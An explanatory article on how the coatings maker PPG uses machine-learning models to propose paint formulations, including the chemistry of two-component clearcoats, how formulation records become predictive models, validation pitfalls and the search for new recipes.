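# How PPG uses AI to formulate new paints and coatings

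## What was reported, and how car clearcoats are made

A coating's formulation is its recipe, which lists the ingredients, their proportions and how to mix them. Chemists have long developed new formulations by mixing a sample, spraying it on a panel, measuring the result, adjusting the recipe and starting again. PPG, an American manufacturer of paints and coatings, now also uses AI models to propose formulations, which its chemists make and test in the laboratory.

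John Keilman described this work in a January 2026 Wall Street Journal article on manufacturers that use AI to develop products. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM), a US trade group, summarised the article in *Manufacturers Use AI to Boost Efficiency*. According to that summary, PPG's scientists built a database of the properties of all the company's products, "overlaid with the laws of chemistry". About a year before the article appeared, PPG asked the AI for a quick-drying clearcoat, the transparent top layer of car paint that gives gloss and protects the colour beneath. The combination of chemicals the AI produced became a commercial product, Deltron Premium Glamour Speed Clearcoat, which NAM says cut drying time in half.

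In *Beyond ChatGPT*, the blogger kendoble (2026) appears to retell the same article, adding that the model took only minutes to suggest a combination PPG's scientists had not tried, and that laboratory tests then confirmed it worked. Those minutes cover only the search. NAM reports that the product development team had already spent several years building digital twins, PPG's name for software models that link a product's formulation to its measured properties, and had then added algorithms that reflect principles of chemistry.

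PPG executives describe the software's share of the work differently. In the 2025 letter to shareholders, *A Message From Our Chairman and Chief Executive Officer*, Tim Knavish counts the clearcoat among the company's "AI-designed coatings". Brad Budde, PPG's chief digital officer, makes a more modest claim in the trade magazine Coatings World. He says digital twins help scientists narrow down the promising chemistries before lab work begins, but do not replace physical testing. Budde's account seems the safer starting point because it allows for the chemists' contribution.

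PPG is based in Pittsburgh and sells coatings for cars, aircraft, ships, packaging, industrial equipment and road markings. It sells them in more than 50 countries, according to its annual filing, PPG (2026). PPG's *2025 Overview* lists net sales of $15.9 billion for that year and an average workforce of 43,500. The company spent $423 million on research and development, a little under 3 percent of sales.

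### What is in a clearcoat

The new clearcoat is for refinish work, the repainting of vehicles in body shops. A car factory can bake a bare painted body in a very hot oven, but that heat would damage the plastics, upholstery and electronics in a finished car. Body shops instead bake at around 140°F (60°C) or let the paint harden without heat. Many have no heating equipment, as Kamber, Argyropoulos and colleagues, chemists at Dow Chemical, pointed out in the magazine CoatingsTech in 2017. The paint therefore has to harden at or near room temperature, which limits the chemistry that can be used.

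PPG does not publish the product's full recipe, but the usual chemistry for this job is a two-component polyurethane. PPG's *Deltron® System*, an explainer for painters, describes the same arrangement. "Two-component" means the painter mixes two liquids shortly before spraying, because they start to react once mixed.

The first liquid contains the resin, the polymer that forms the solid film. In a refinish clearcoat this is typically an acrylic polyol, a chain of acrylic units with hydroxyl groups (–OH, an oxygen atom bound to a hydrogen atom) attached at intervals. According to an article in the trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry (PCI), the acrylic polyol is the most important component of the formulation, with the largest effect on appearance, durability and solvent content. The resin's designer mainly controls which units go into the chain and how long the chain is.

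The second liquid is the hardener. Its molecules carry isocyanate groups (–N=C=O), and when an isocyanate group meets a hydroxyl group the two join in a urethane link:

R–N=C=O + HO–R′ → R–NH–CO–O–R′

A common hardener is the trimer of hexamethylene diisocyanate (HDI), which consists of three HDI molecules joined in a ring, with three reactive ends pointing outwards. Each end can bond to a hydroxyl group on a different resin chain, and each chain has several of these groups. This reaction, called curing, soon links the whole film into a single three-dimensional network that solvents can swell but not dissolve. Isocyanates are hazardous to breathe, so painters who spray them need a proper respirator.

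The proportion of hardener to resin matters because with far too little hardener, many hydroxyl groups are left unreacted and the film stays soft. The 2025 study *Substituting Fossil-Based into Bio-Based Isocyanates for Resin and Dispersion Polyurethane Coatings* used one isocyanate group for every hydroxyl group. One of its HDI hardeners weighed 195 grams per mole of isocyanate groups, so if 600 grams of resin contained one mole of hydroxyl groups (an invented figure), it would need 195 grams of that hardener. A ratio like this is easy to write into software as a fixed rule. It may be the kind of thing the Journal meant by "laws of chemistry", but PPG has not published which rules it built in.

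The rest of the can is solvent, catalyst and additives. Solvent thins the resin enough to spray. *Impact of Resin Molecular Weight on Drying Kinetics and Sag of Coatings* (Issa, Barancyk and colleagues, 2024), a study with two PPG co-authors, used model clearcoats of 45 percent resin and 55 percent solvent by weight, which it describes as standard for automotive paint. Many of these solvents are volatile organic compounds (VOCs), which the law limits because they evaporate into the air. A very small amount of catalyst speeds up the reaction between resin and hardener. PCI describes dibutyltin dilaurate, a tin compound, as the main catalyst for urethane coatings. Some additives help the liquid break into fine droplets at the spray gun or flow out evenly on the panel. Others absorb ultraviolet light. *Selecting the right clearcoat*, in the body-shop magazine FenderBender, ranks these absorbers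 and film thickness as the main factors in durability.

### From the spray gun to a hard film

Once the painter stirs in the hardener, the mixture slowly thickens. The time before it becomes too thick to spray is its pot life. Sprayed droplets land on the panel, merge and level out under surface tension. Solvent evaporates, quickly at first, in a stage painters call the flash. Meanwhile the network keeps growing, at room temperature or faster in a heated booth, until the film is hard enough to handle. The film keeps hardening for some time after that.

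Drying combines two simultaneous processes, solvent loss and chemical cure. Issa and colleagues isolated solvent loss by leaving out the hardener. They spread films of twelve acrylic resins, each in a fast and a slow solvent blend, on glass slides and weighed them every three seconds for two hours. One film thinned from about 130 to about 50 micrometres within ten minutes.

The results show why choosing a faster solvent is not enough to fix drying time. The fast blend had roughly three times the vapour pressure of the slow one, but the films dried only about twice as fast. After ten minutes, films with the fast blend still held between 45 and 65 percent of their solvent, depending on the resin, compared with 68 to 80 percent for the slow blend. After two hours, about 5 percent of the solvent remained in films with the shortest resin chains and about 14 percent in those with the longest, whichever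 blend Issa and colleagues had used. By then the film is so viscous that the drying rate depends mainly on how quickly solvent moves through it, rather than how readily it evaporates from the surface.

Their diffusion model puts a number on this. The time for a film to lose half its solvent is roughly

t ≈ 0.2 × L² / D

where L is the thickness of the film and D the diffusivity, a measure of how readily solvent moves through it. With D constant, a film twice as thick takes four times as long. The real penalty is probably smaller, because the measured D rose with thickness: a thick film stays liquid for longer, and solvent moves more easily through liquid.

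### Why speed usually costs something

A wet clearcoat needs time to level and release its solvent before it sets.

When the solvent evaporates too fast, the droplets stiffen before they merge into a smooth surface, and the finish has the dimpled texture that painters call orange peel. PPG's *Orange Peel*, a troubleshooting page for painters, lists too fast a hardener as another cause. In a defect called solvent pop, according to BASF's *Pop*, the surface of the film "skins over" and the trapped solvent turns to vapour, which bursts through and leaves a small crater. PPG's *Solvent Pop* lists too high a bake temperature as another cause, so a shop cannot safely make up for a slow paint by turning up the heat. According to PPG, a solvent that is too fast can also cause dieback, a loss of gloss after spraying.

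A stronger catalyst speeds up the cure instead, but it also shortens the working time. The reaction that hardens the film on the car also thickens the paint in the cup, so a painter with a large job may find that the last of the mix no longer sprays properly.

Paint that dries too slowly can also be a problem, because a film that stays runny for too long on a door or a wing slides down and leaves sags. Issa and colleagues found that longer resin chains slow drying but tend to reduce sag, because they thicken the liquid. A chemist who shortens the chains to release solvent sooner therefore loses some protection against sagging.

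Air-quality rules further limit the choice of solvents. For years, formulators of low-VOC clearcoats relied on two solvents that the rules did not count as VOCs, PCBTF (known in the trade as Oxsol) and tert-butyl acetate. California's health agency raised concerns that both may cause cancer, and in November 2024 the air regulator for the Los Angeles region adopted an amendment to remove them from coatings. According to PCI, the remaining options are mainly acetone and similar solvents, which evaporate very fast and raise the risks of popping and poor appearance described above.

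kendoble calls the link between fast drying and worse looks one of the "iron laws" of manufacturing. That is too strong. The link is a regularity of the usual ingredients, and chemists have loosened it before, without any AI that they mention. Kamber and colleagues did it by replacing the chemistry. Their Dow primer uses no isocyanate, and its crosslinker (the part that links the chains) sits in the pot in a form that ethanol keeps inactive. On the panel the ethanol evaporates, and only then does the crosslinker go to work. The primer was ready to sand after 40 minutes, against 180 for commercial isocyanate primers, and the painters could still spray a mixed batch about 24 hours later. These are a supplier's tests of its own technology, and on primers, where gloss does not matter. Still, the result separates pot life from drying speed quite clearly.

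A smaller change, such as adding a known ingredient, can help too. PCI reports on an ordinary acrylic topcoat to which a supplier added 10 percent cellulose acetate butyrate, a long-established additive for flow and levelling. After half an hour at 60°C, the topcoat was harder than the version without the additive was even eight hours later. It also had a longer pot life.

### A new recipe or a new molecule

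The cellulose additive and the Dow primer are examples of two kinds of invention that are often confused in news about AI in chemistry. A new formulation combines substances that a company can already buy or make, while a new molecule has to be synthesised first.

The second job takes much longer. In *Diazirine-Functionalized Polyurethane Crosslinkers for Isocyanate-Free Curing of Polyol-Based Coatings* (2024), chemists took the common HDI trimer and attached a different reactive group to each of its three arms. They had to work out a synthesis, then confirm the product's structure by infrared spectroscopy and other methods. To sell such a substance, a company also needs a way to produce it by the tonne, and in the United States it must notify the Environmental Protection Agency before manufacture begins. A new recipe of familiar ingredients requires few of these steps and can go to the spray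 booth the same day.

The public evidence on PPG concerns recipes. NAM refers to a "chemical combination". In Chemical Processing's *How PPG Is Using AI to Crack Coatings Formulation*, PPG staff describe models that generate thousands of formulas and chemists who set sensible limits on them. For a second clearcoat, the team used the model to arrive at three resins and a range of proportions. The line between a new recipe and a new ingredient is unclear, because PPG makes resins itself. The twelve resins in the study by Issa and colleagues came from a standard PPG procedure and differed in chain length and in the ratios of the same few building blocks. A resin of this kind can be new in that nobody has made that exact version, even though its chemistry is familiar. PPG has not said whether its fast clearcoat contains such a resin.

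Recipes may sound like the easy case, but there are a great many of them. Suppose a clearcoat has ten ingredients and a chemist wants to try each at five levels. That gives

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 formulations.

Testing every combination of ten ingredients at five levels each would take over 1,300 years at 20 tests a day, with no days off. These figures are illustrative, since PPG has not disclosed how many ingredients or levels its models cover. An eleventh ingredient would multiply the number of tests by five. The calculation also assumes that the ten ingredients have already been chosen, and there are about ten billion ways to choose ten from fifty. "It is impossible for a human to search every possible combination," Jun Deng, a technical manager at PPG, told the Journal.

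Real tests are also slow. Issa and colleagues varied only the resin and the solvent, which made 24 formulations. Each needed at least five repeats of two hours, so the weighing alone took at least 240 hours. That total doesn't include adding a hardener or checking gloss.

The figure of 9.8 million recipes proves less than it seems to, however, because no chemist tests recipes at random. Most would be obviously bad, with far too little hardener or so much solvent that the film runs off the door, and an experienced formulator rules them out without testing them. Formulators usually start from a product that works and change one or two things, or use a statistical plan that covers ten ingredients in a few dozen well-chosen mixtures. With the first method, they will probably never find a good recipe that differs from the old one in five ways at once if each change is harmful by itself.

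A wider search is feasible because a coating's properties mostly change gradually as its recipe changes. A clearcoat with slightly more of one solvent usually behaves much like the original, so PPG's existing measurements help predict how recipes that nobody has mixed yet will behave.

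## How formulation records become a model that predicts performance

Old measurements help with a new recipe only after someone has put them in a form that software can compare. PPG's product developers spent several years doing this, according to NAM, and the company has described the result only in outline. GK Cheong, a senior data scientist at PPG, told Chemical Processing that the company's AI models link formulations to performance and that its digital twin is based on historical data. A 2024 Waterborne Symposium biography of Daniel Moyano, head of PPG's science and technology digital team, describes his methods as "chemistry-informed Machine Learning".

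In *Value Creation Through Open Innovation at PPG* (2021), Sharon Feng, then the company's director of corporate science and technology, listed machine learning among the subjects of university research that PPG funds. Feng also mentioned new methods and projects "based on images and formulation".

A "digital twin" of a coating formulation is probably something like a predictive model built on a large table of past recipes and test results. Engineers usually use the term for a model of one physical object, such as a jet engine, that sensors on the object keep up to date, but nobody at PPG has described a live feed like that for its coatings. The standard way to build a formulation twin is well known, though PPG's version may differ in any of the details.

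### Turning a recipe into a row of numbers

Each past batch becomes one row of a table. Some columns hold the inputs (what the chemist mixed and how they applied it), and the others hold the outputs (what the laboratory then measured). European Coatings' *Machine learning transforms design of surface coatings*, a report on a 2025 review by Le, Nguyen, Kaminski and colleagues, lists chemical composition, structure and processing conditions as the usual inputs, and drying time as one example of an output.

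Three invented clearcoats, all baked at 60°C, might look like this. The ingredient columns are fractions of the total weight.

| Batch | Resin | Hardener | Fast solvent | Slow solvent | Catalyst and additives | Resin equivalent weight (g) | Film (µm) | Drying time (min) | Gloss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.156 | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.014 | 500 | 50 | 35 | 89 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.156 | 0.330 | 0.100 | 0.014 | 500 | 50 | 28 | 81 |
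| 3 | 0.400 | 0.156 | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.014 | 400 | 50 | 44 | 88 |

The ingredient fractions in each row sum to 1, so no ingredient's fraction can change alone. In batch 2, the chemist added fast solvent and took out the same weight of slow solvent. It is impossible to tell from the table whether the extra fast solvent or the missing slow solvent spoiled the gloss. Other batches, in which fast solvent replaced a different ingredient, would help to separate the two effects.

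The columns also differ in scale. Raising the catalyst from 0.0005 to 0.001 doubles the dose and could change the drying time substantially, while the same change in solvent would be too small to notice. Modellers therefore rescale each column before fitting the model, so that a typical change is about the same size in every column.

Resins are harder to represent than solvents. They are usually described by measurable traits, called descriptors, because if each resin simply had its own column, a new resin's column would contain only zeros and the existing records would provide no information about it. Three obvious descriptors for a clearcoat are the hydroxyl content, the molecular weight (in effect, the chain length) and the glass transition temperature, at which a polymer goes from hard and glassy to soft and rubbery. A few descriptors like these would capture most of the differences among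 the twelve resins that Issa and colleagues tested.

Some descriptors come from a calculation, which spares the chemist a measurement. The Fox equation, an old rule of thumb in polymer chemistry, estimates the glass transition temperature T of a chain made from two building blocks:

1/T = w₁/T₁ + w₂/T₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weight fractions of the two building blocks, and T₁ and T₂ are the glass transition temperatures, in kelvin, of polymers made from each block alone. Pure poly(methyl methacrylate) softens at about 378 K and pure poly(butyl acrylate) at about 219 K, so a polymer made from a 70:30 mix of their building blocks should soften at about 310 K, or 37°C. The estimate is more accurate for long chains than for the short ones in fast-drying clearcoats, whose glass transition temperature tends to be lower than the equation predicts.

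Machine learning can supply descriptors too. European Coatings' *QSPR models forecast Tg across diverse polymer libraries* (2026) describes a comparison of several methods for predicting the glass transition temperature of 250 polymers from 17 features of their molecules. A small neural network was the most accurate. A company could feed such a model's predictions into a second model that predicts drying time, but errors in the first model's predictions would then affect the second's.

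Other parts of a recipe are harder to write as numbers. In *Scaling laws in machine learning on non-ideal experimental data enable inverse design*, Shizume, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that coatings with the same nominal composition can form quite different films, depending on the order of mixing, how hard they were stirred and how they dried. Old notebooks often leave these details out because everyone in the laboratory knew how the mixing was done.

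Much of the output data is also missing, because one project measures gloss and hardness, another measures scratch resistance, and few measure everything. Appearance defects are a particular problem because chemists have traditionally judged them by eye. According to Feng's presentation, PPG had kept photographs of panels mostly as records, but was working with universities on software that could analyse them for defects.

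The records then have to be cleaned up, because the same solvent may appear under three trade names, or one site may record parts by volume and another parts by weight. In an interview by López (2026), *How digitalisation is turning coatings data into smarter R&D decisions*, Özlem Ünlü Işık of the paint maker Kansai Altan discusses a similar problem, the company's task of connecting formulation knowledge scattered across different places. *How to build a successful foundation for a digital formulation program*, a guide from the supplier Dow that strongly favors digital laboratories, still describes the move from manual work as "far from simple". PPG says its archive holds more than half a million reports and experiments, but written reports have to be converted into structured data, and the company has not said how much of the archive it has converted.

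### Putting the chemistry in

The clearest chemical rule in a two-component clearcoat is the match between isocyanate and hydroxyl groups. Chemists work it out with equivalent weights. A resin's equivalent weight is the number of grams that contain one mole of hydroxyl groups, and that mole is called one equivalent. If the resin has an equivalent weight of 500 grams, then 100 grams of it hold

100 ÷ 500 = 0.2 equivalents.

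For a 1:1 match, the hardener has to bring 0.2 equivalents of isocyanate. A hardener with an equivalent weight of 195 grams therefore needs

0.2 × 195 = 39 grams.

Batches 1 and 3 in the table show why this ratio needs its own column. Both contain resin and hardener in the proportion 100 to 39 by weight. But the resin in batch 3 has an equivalent weight of 400, so 100 grams of it contain 0.25 equivalents of hydroxyl groups. The 39 grams of hardener can react with only 80 percent of these, and the film stays softer.

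One line of code can add the ratio to every row. A model could work out the ratio from the raw columns if it had enough examples, but experimental records are scarce. Calculating it in advance leaves those records for learning what nobody can work out from theory, such as how a given blend of solvents affects gloss.

This simple calculation is easy to get wrong in old data because resins usually arrive already dissolved. If the 100 grams in the notebook were a solution with 70 percent resin, they contained 0.14 equivalents and needed 27.3 grams of hardener. Someone who misses this will compute a ratio of 1.0 for a batch that had 43 percent too much hardener. Data sheets can also cause errors because many give a hydroxyl number (milligrams of potassium hydroxide per gram of resin) instead of the equivalent weight. Dividing 56,100 by the hydroxyl number gives the equivalent weight, so a value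 of 112 corresponds to about 500 grams.

Other useful computed inputs include the VOC content, the average evaporation rate of the solvent blend, and the square of the film thickness. The last comes from the diffusion model that Issa and colleagues used. That model probably overstates the penalty for thick films, but this does little harm when thickness squared is only an input, because the predictive model can give it less weight if the data show a weaker effect.

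A rule can also serve as a hard limit, so the software rejects any recipe that breaks it. For example, fractions must sum to 1, and the VOC content must stay below the legal maximum. Such limits need no data, but a badly chosen one can exclude good recipes, and adding data won't correct the mistake. Clearcoat chemists often add slightly more hardener than the 1:1 match requires, partly because moisture in the air uses up some of the isocyanate. Fixing the ratio at exactly 1.00 would therefore rule out many good products.

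A more elaborate method, the physics-informed neural network, builds a known physical equation into the training. Training normally adjusts a model to minimise its errors on past data, but here it also penalises predictions that violate the equation. *Modeling Membrane Degradation in PEM Electrolyzers with Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper on the membranes in hydrogen-making equipment, compares two networks with the same architecture, settings and data, only one of which was trained with an equation. The plain network fitted its training data too closely and gave physically inconsistent forecasts beyond them, while the one with the equation continued to forecast well. Using this method for paint requires a known equation. Solvent loss has one, at least roughly, but gloss after spraying has none of comparable simplicity.

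PPG's public remarks are most consistent with setting hard limits on the model. Daniel Connor, PPG's global technical director for automotive refinish, told Chemical Processing that the team tries to teach the model "some rational bounds" drawn from chemists' knowledge. The "algorithms reflecting chemistry principles" in NAM's summary could be computed inputs, built-in equations, or both.

### From the table to a prediction

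A predictive model is a formula fitted to the table. In general form it is

y = f(x) + ε

where x is the list of inputs for one recipe, y is a measured property such as drying time, f is the unknown relationship between them, and ε is error. The error term covers everything that makes the same recipe give different results on different days, from a warm laboratory to an unsteady hand with the spray gun. If repeat tests of one clearcoat vary by five minutes, no model can reliably predict a single test more closely than that. Usually each property gets its own f, so a clearcoat might need one model for drying time, another for gloss and a third for hardness.

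One popular choice for small tables is the Gaussian process. It assumes that similar recipes have similar properties, and it returns a best estimate together with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. For a new recipe x₀ these are

μ(x₀) = m + c₀ᵀ (C + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m)

s²(x₀) = c(x₀, x₀) − c₀ᵀ (C + σ²I)⁻¹ c₀

The first line gives the mean μ, which is the prediction, and the second gives the variance s², whose square root s is the typical error. The symbols on the right are as follows:

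- m is the value to expect before looking at any data, such as the average drying time. In (y − m) it is subtracted from every result.
- y is now the list of all past results, one for each of n recipes.
- c(x, x′) is the covariance function. It gives a large number for two similar recipes and a number near zero for two very different ones. A common form is v × exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between the recipes, ℓ sets how far a resemblance reaches, and v is the variance of the property across all recipes.
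- C is an n-by-n table of this function for every pair of past recipes, and c₀ is the list of its values between the new recipe and each past one.
- σ² is the variance of the measurement error, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, and ⁻¹ is the matrix version of dividing.

With a single past recipe, all of this shrinks to ordinary arithmetic. Suppose clearcoats take 60 minutes to dry on average and typically differ from that by 20 minutes, so m = 60 and v = 400. Measurement error is about 5 minutes, so σ² = 25. The one recipe on record dried in 40 minutes. For a new recipe very like it, with c₀ at 90 percent of v, or 360:

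μ = 60 + (360 ÷ 425) × (40 − 60) ≈ 43 minutes

s² = 400 − 360² ÷ 425 ≈ 95, so s ≈ 10 minutes

For a recipe that has little in common with the measured one, with c₀ at 10 percent of v, the same calculation gives 58 minutes, give or take 20. The prediction is close to the average, and the uncertainty is about as large as it was before any measurements.

An error of ten minutes may be small enough for choosing what to test, even for a product whose selling point is speed. Suppose two candidates have predicted drying times of 30 and 45 minutes, each with a typical error of 10 minutes. If the errors are independent, the first will dry faster about 86 percent of the time. Keith Moquin, who leads digital work in PPG's science and technology group, seems to mean something like this when he says that AI can give "directional accuracy".

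The second formula does not include the past results y. Once the modeller has set v, ℓ and σ², the uncertainty depends only on where the old recipes lie in relation to the new one. If half the drying times in the archive are wrong in the same direction, the predictions will be wrong too, but the error bars will be no wider than if the times were correct.

Tree ensembles are the main alternative for tables of this size. A decision tree sorts recipes by a series of tests, such as whether the catalyst is above a certain level, and predicts the average result of the past recipes in the same group. A random forest averages hundreds of such trees. Forests need little tuning and cope well with odd columns and sudden jumps, but an average can never be lower than the lowest number that goes into it. Suppose some old clearcoats dried in 25 minutes because of a fast solvent, and others in 25 minutes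 because of a short-chain resin. A recipe with both might dry in 18 minutes, but a random forest with no record below 25 could not predict that. This is a serious drawback for a company that wants a clearcoat that dries faster than any it has made. Boosted trees, such as the widely used XGBoost, add up many small corrections and can predict values somewhat outside the range of past results.

Neural networks pass their inputs through layers of adjustable weights and can fit almost any shape of relationship. Unlike random forests, they can predict values below the lowest in their training data, but their predictions far from the data can be wildly off, and with few records they easily fit the noise. They can still do well on small datasets, despite the standard advice to use them only when data are plentiful. A neural network performed best in the comparison on 250 polymers, and Le and colleagues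 count neural networks among the most common choices in coatings research. Gaussian processes are harder to use on large datasets, because their matrix calculation takes about eight times as long whenever the number of records doubles.

PPG has not disclosed which type of model it uses. One of its patents, *Systems and methods for determining a coating formulation* (Beymore, 2020), applies a Bayesian process, and Gaussian processes are also Bayesian methods. But that patent is about identifying the pigments in a colour that a painter needs to match, a task that doesn't arise with clearcoats because they have no pigment.

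### What company records and robots have produced

Researchers have also trained machine learning models on historical formula data from Axalta, a PPG competitor. Schwartz, Poerio and colleagues describe the work in *Artificial intelligence for paints/coatings manufacturing*. Three of the six researchers work at Axalta and the others at Drexel University. The study appeared in January 2024 as a chapter of *Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing*, edited by Soroush and Braatz.

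Schwartz and colleagues' models predict the quality of the finished paint from the properties and amounts of its ingredients and the type and conditions of the process. They chose machine learning because these relationships are too complex for physical and chemical equations to describe fully. They also discuss what machine learning methods would need to capture the relationships better, so they evidently did not consider the problem solved. Their chapter suggests that PPG's general approach is fairly ordinary for a large paint company, however good PPG's own version is.

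An earlier patent application, *Method and apparatus for predicting properties of a chemical mixture*, describes neural networks that predict a paint's hiding, its ability to cover what lies beneath, from the masses of its components. The inventors tried the method on four collision-repair paint systems, two for solid colours and two for metallic or pearlescent ones.

The accuracy of such models depends heavily on the amount of data. *Machine Learning Assisted Design of Complex and High Entropy Alloys* (2026) is near the lower end, with 82 measurements across seven elements, a typical size for a single laboratory project. It covers thin metal coatings deposited from vapour, not paint. A random forest, XGBoost and a rule-based "fuzzy" system predicted composition from the process settings with an R² of about 0.45 to 0.52. R² is the share of the variation in the measurements that a model accounts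 for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. These models accounted for about half the variation, which is enough for a first screening but far too little to replace a test.

At the other extreme, Shizume and colleagues built a robot that mixes paints from seven liquids (a polymer solution, a solvent and five pigment dispersions) and puts drops of them on aluminium-coated glass, 384 to a plate. Each plate dries for an hour at 60°C, and the robot then measures how every spot absorbs visible and infrared light. One plate takes about 580 minutes. The team made 11,520 coatings for radiative cooling, in which surfaces shed heat to the sky. The nine variables were the seven liquids and the volume and speed of the drop.

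They then trained neural networks on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 of these samples. The error fell along a power law,

error ∝ D^(−a)

where D is the number of training samples and a is a constant. Each tenfold increase in data therefore cuts the error by the same proportion. The constant was almost the same for all three of their models, including one that predicts the spectrum from the recipe, and Shizume and colleagues conclude that the data mattered more than the choice of model.

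Under a power law, more data keep improving the model, and a manager at a paint company can estimate by how much before collecting them. But each further improvement of the same proportion requires multiplying the number of samples by the same factor. Going from 10 samples to 100 takes the robot a little over two hours, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes more than nine days. At the pace Issa and colleagues weighed their films, that last step would take more than ten years.

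The result also may not carry over to a company archive. Shizume and colleagues picked their recipes at random across the whole range, whereas chemists at a paint maker spend decades making small changes to products that already sell. Ten thousand records from such an archive may be mostly variations on a few dozen successful recipes, and so contain much less information than ten thousand random ones. PPG has some means of filling the gaps. Feng's presentation lists high-throughput methods, which run many small experiments quickly, among the activities at the company's research centre in Allison Park, Pennsylvania. PPG has not disclosed whether the clearcoat data came from there.

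### Where the predictions go wrong

The most damaging gap in an archive is often the missing records of failed batches. If a chemist adds too much catalyst, the mix may set in the cup before it can be sprayed and measured, so the batch is never recorded. The remaining records contain only moderate doses, and among those, more catalyst means faster drying. A model fitted to them will tend to recommend even more catalyst.

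Chemists Alex Norquist and Josh Schrier at Haverford College ran into this problem when synthesizing new compounds. With the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, they showed the value of sharing unsuccessful syntheses and using them in machine learning. The records had to be typed in by hand from old notebooks. Shizume and colleagues likewise kept clumped and patchy coatings in their training data, and the error still fell steadily as the data grew.

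Changes in test methods cause subtler problems. "Drying time" can mean the time until dust no longer sticks, until a finger leaves no mark, or until the painter can polish the panel. Gloss readings of the same surface differ with the angle of measurement. If a laboratory changed its gloss angle in the same year that it replaced a solvent, the new solvent would appear to have changed the gloss, and a model could not separate the two effects from the numbers alone. Keeping a separate column for each method avoids the confusion but leaves more blanks. If the laboratory has kept its old panels, a better fix is to measure a few dozen of them both ways and work out a conversion. Le and colleagues list the availability, quality and standardisation of data among the main obstacles in the field, which they consider to be at an early stage.

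Better record-keeping cannot solve the problem of ingredients missing from the data. An archive full of recipes with PCBTF, the solvent that Los Angeles regulators are removing from coatings, is little help in predicting what happens without it. Descriptors such as evaporation rate help if the replacement resembles an ingredient already in the data. Shizume and colleagues expect their own models to be most reliable within the range of the training data, and warn that the learned rules may not transfer to other coating chemistries.

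A 2026 review by Rojas-Valdivia and colleagues finds a similar weakness in models that predict how coatings degrade and corrode. According to European Coatings' *Physics-informed AI models tackle coating corrosion prediction*, the review identifies five persistent limitations. In plainer words:

- The training score adds up errors in different units, so the balance between fitting the data and obeying the physics is partly arbitrary.
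- The models do not fully enforce conservation laws or the fact that some processes cannot run backwards, so a prediction may include damage that heals itself.
- They treat the movement of substances through a coating too simply and neglect the effect of its past exposure.
- They lose track of the shape of the damage when corrosion pits form and merge.
- Researchers rarely test them properly on conditions unlike those in the training data.

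Pits and exposure history matter little for how fast a fresh clearcoat dries, but the lack of testing outside the training data is a serious problem, because developers looking for new products deliberately move away from the old ones. Rojas-Valdivia and colleagues propose a framework to address all five problems, which they present as an untested hypothesis.

A model can also be tested badly by accident. The usual test hides a random fifth of the rows, trains the model on the rest and compares its predictions with the hidden results. With formulation data, this test can be far too easy. The 24 formulations that Issa and colleagues tested would fill at least 120 rows, counting repeats. If 24 of those rows were hidden at random, almost every one would have a repeat of the same formulation in the training set. A model could score very well by looking up the repeat's result, so the score wouldn't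 measure how well it predicts the performance of recipes that nobody has mixed.

Grouped validation deals with this by withholding whole groups of records from training. Withholding all the repeats of a formulation tests whether the model can handle a new mixture of known ingredients. Withholding every row with a particular resin tests whether it can handle a new resin, which is harder. A company can also train on everything up to some year and predict what came later, which is closest to how it would use the model. *A Physics-Informed Hybrid Forward-Inverse Machine Learning Framework for High-Dimensional Sparse Recipe Reconstruction* (2026), a study of industrial dye recipes for textiles, uses grouped validation to check its predictions and uncertainty estimates. Accuracy figures for formulation models need to be reported with the kind of split used, since the same model can look excellent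 on one and useless on another. PPG has not published accuracy figures for any kind of split.

When a model predicts poorly for a new resin or solvent, the usual fix is to make some coatings with that ingredient and add the results to the training data. PPG seems to do this. For its second low-VOC clearcoat project, Chemical Processing reports, the team added new data to the existing model, which widened the range of formulations it could predict.

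## How the software proposes new formulations

A predictive model needs a recipe as input, but a product developer starts with only a list of desired properties. Modellers use the term "inverse design" for the search for recipes that should have those properties.

In practice, most of the calculation still runs forwards, from recipe to properties. Chemists set targets, such as a maximum bake time and a minimum gloss, and limits on the ingredients. Software generates candidate recipes within those limits, and the predictive models estimate each one's properties. The team discards nearly all of the candidates and makes the remaining few in the laboratory. The test results become new rows in the table, and the modellers refit the models, so the next round starts with slightly better predictions.

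Cheong told Chemical Processing that the models generate thousands of formulas, which the team then narrows down according to the outcomes it wants. PPG has not said how its software generates the formulas. The common methods are random sampling followed by screening, Bayesian optimisation, and generative models that produce recipes for a given target.

### Setting targets and limits

The team has to specify what a clearcoat must do besides dry quickly, because the fastest-drying one would harden before the painter could apply it. The desired properties often conflict. Faster curing might affect adhesion, according to Plastics Engineering (2026), and better corrosion resistance might make a coating less flexible.

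One option is to combine all the properties into a single score, but that requires deciding how much each one counts relative to the others. If one point of gloss counts as much as one minute of baking, a clearcoat with a gloss of 84 that bakes in 3 minutes scores the same as one with a gloss of 90 that bakes in 9, even though a body shop that cares about finish would refuse the duller one regardless of how fast it bakes.

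Setting a threshold for most properties and optimising only one avoids this. *When Less is More* (2025), a study of plastics made partly from recycled material, targeted a particular melt flow rate, which measures how easily the molten plastic flows. Stiffness and impact strength only had to exceed a minimum. Virgin polypropylene and recycled plastic could each make up as much as 100 percent of the mix, but the study capped filler at 30 percent and the additive for toughness at 20 percent.

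At PPG, limits on the ingredients are where the chemists come in. Connor told Chemical Processing that the purpose of the "rational bounds" is to reduce the number of formulations, and even modest bounds do this very well. If chemists can rule out two of the five levels for each of ten ingredients, the 9.8 million possible formulations shrink to

3¹⁰ = 59,049,

a cut of more than 99 percent.

Other limits come from purchasing. CoatingsTech (2024) lists rising raw material costs and supply shortages among the reasons for reformulating existing products with fewer, cheaper or more readily available ingredients. In *Shaping the next era of coatings*, PPG's chief technology officer, David Bem, writes that research teams must be able to change formulas quickly when the raw materials market changes. If a solvent becomes unavailable, the team can set its upper limit to zero and run the search again.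 The fast clearcoat had such a limit from the start because PPG's engineers wanted to do without Oxsol.

Laboratory equipment can also limit formulations. In the robot experiment by Shizume and colleagues, any liquid added to a 270-microlitre paint had to measure at least 6.5 microlitres, because smaller amounts did not detach properly from the pipette.

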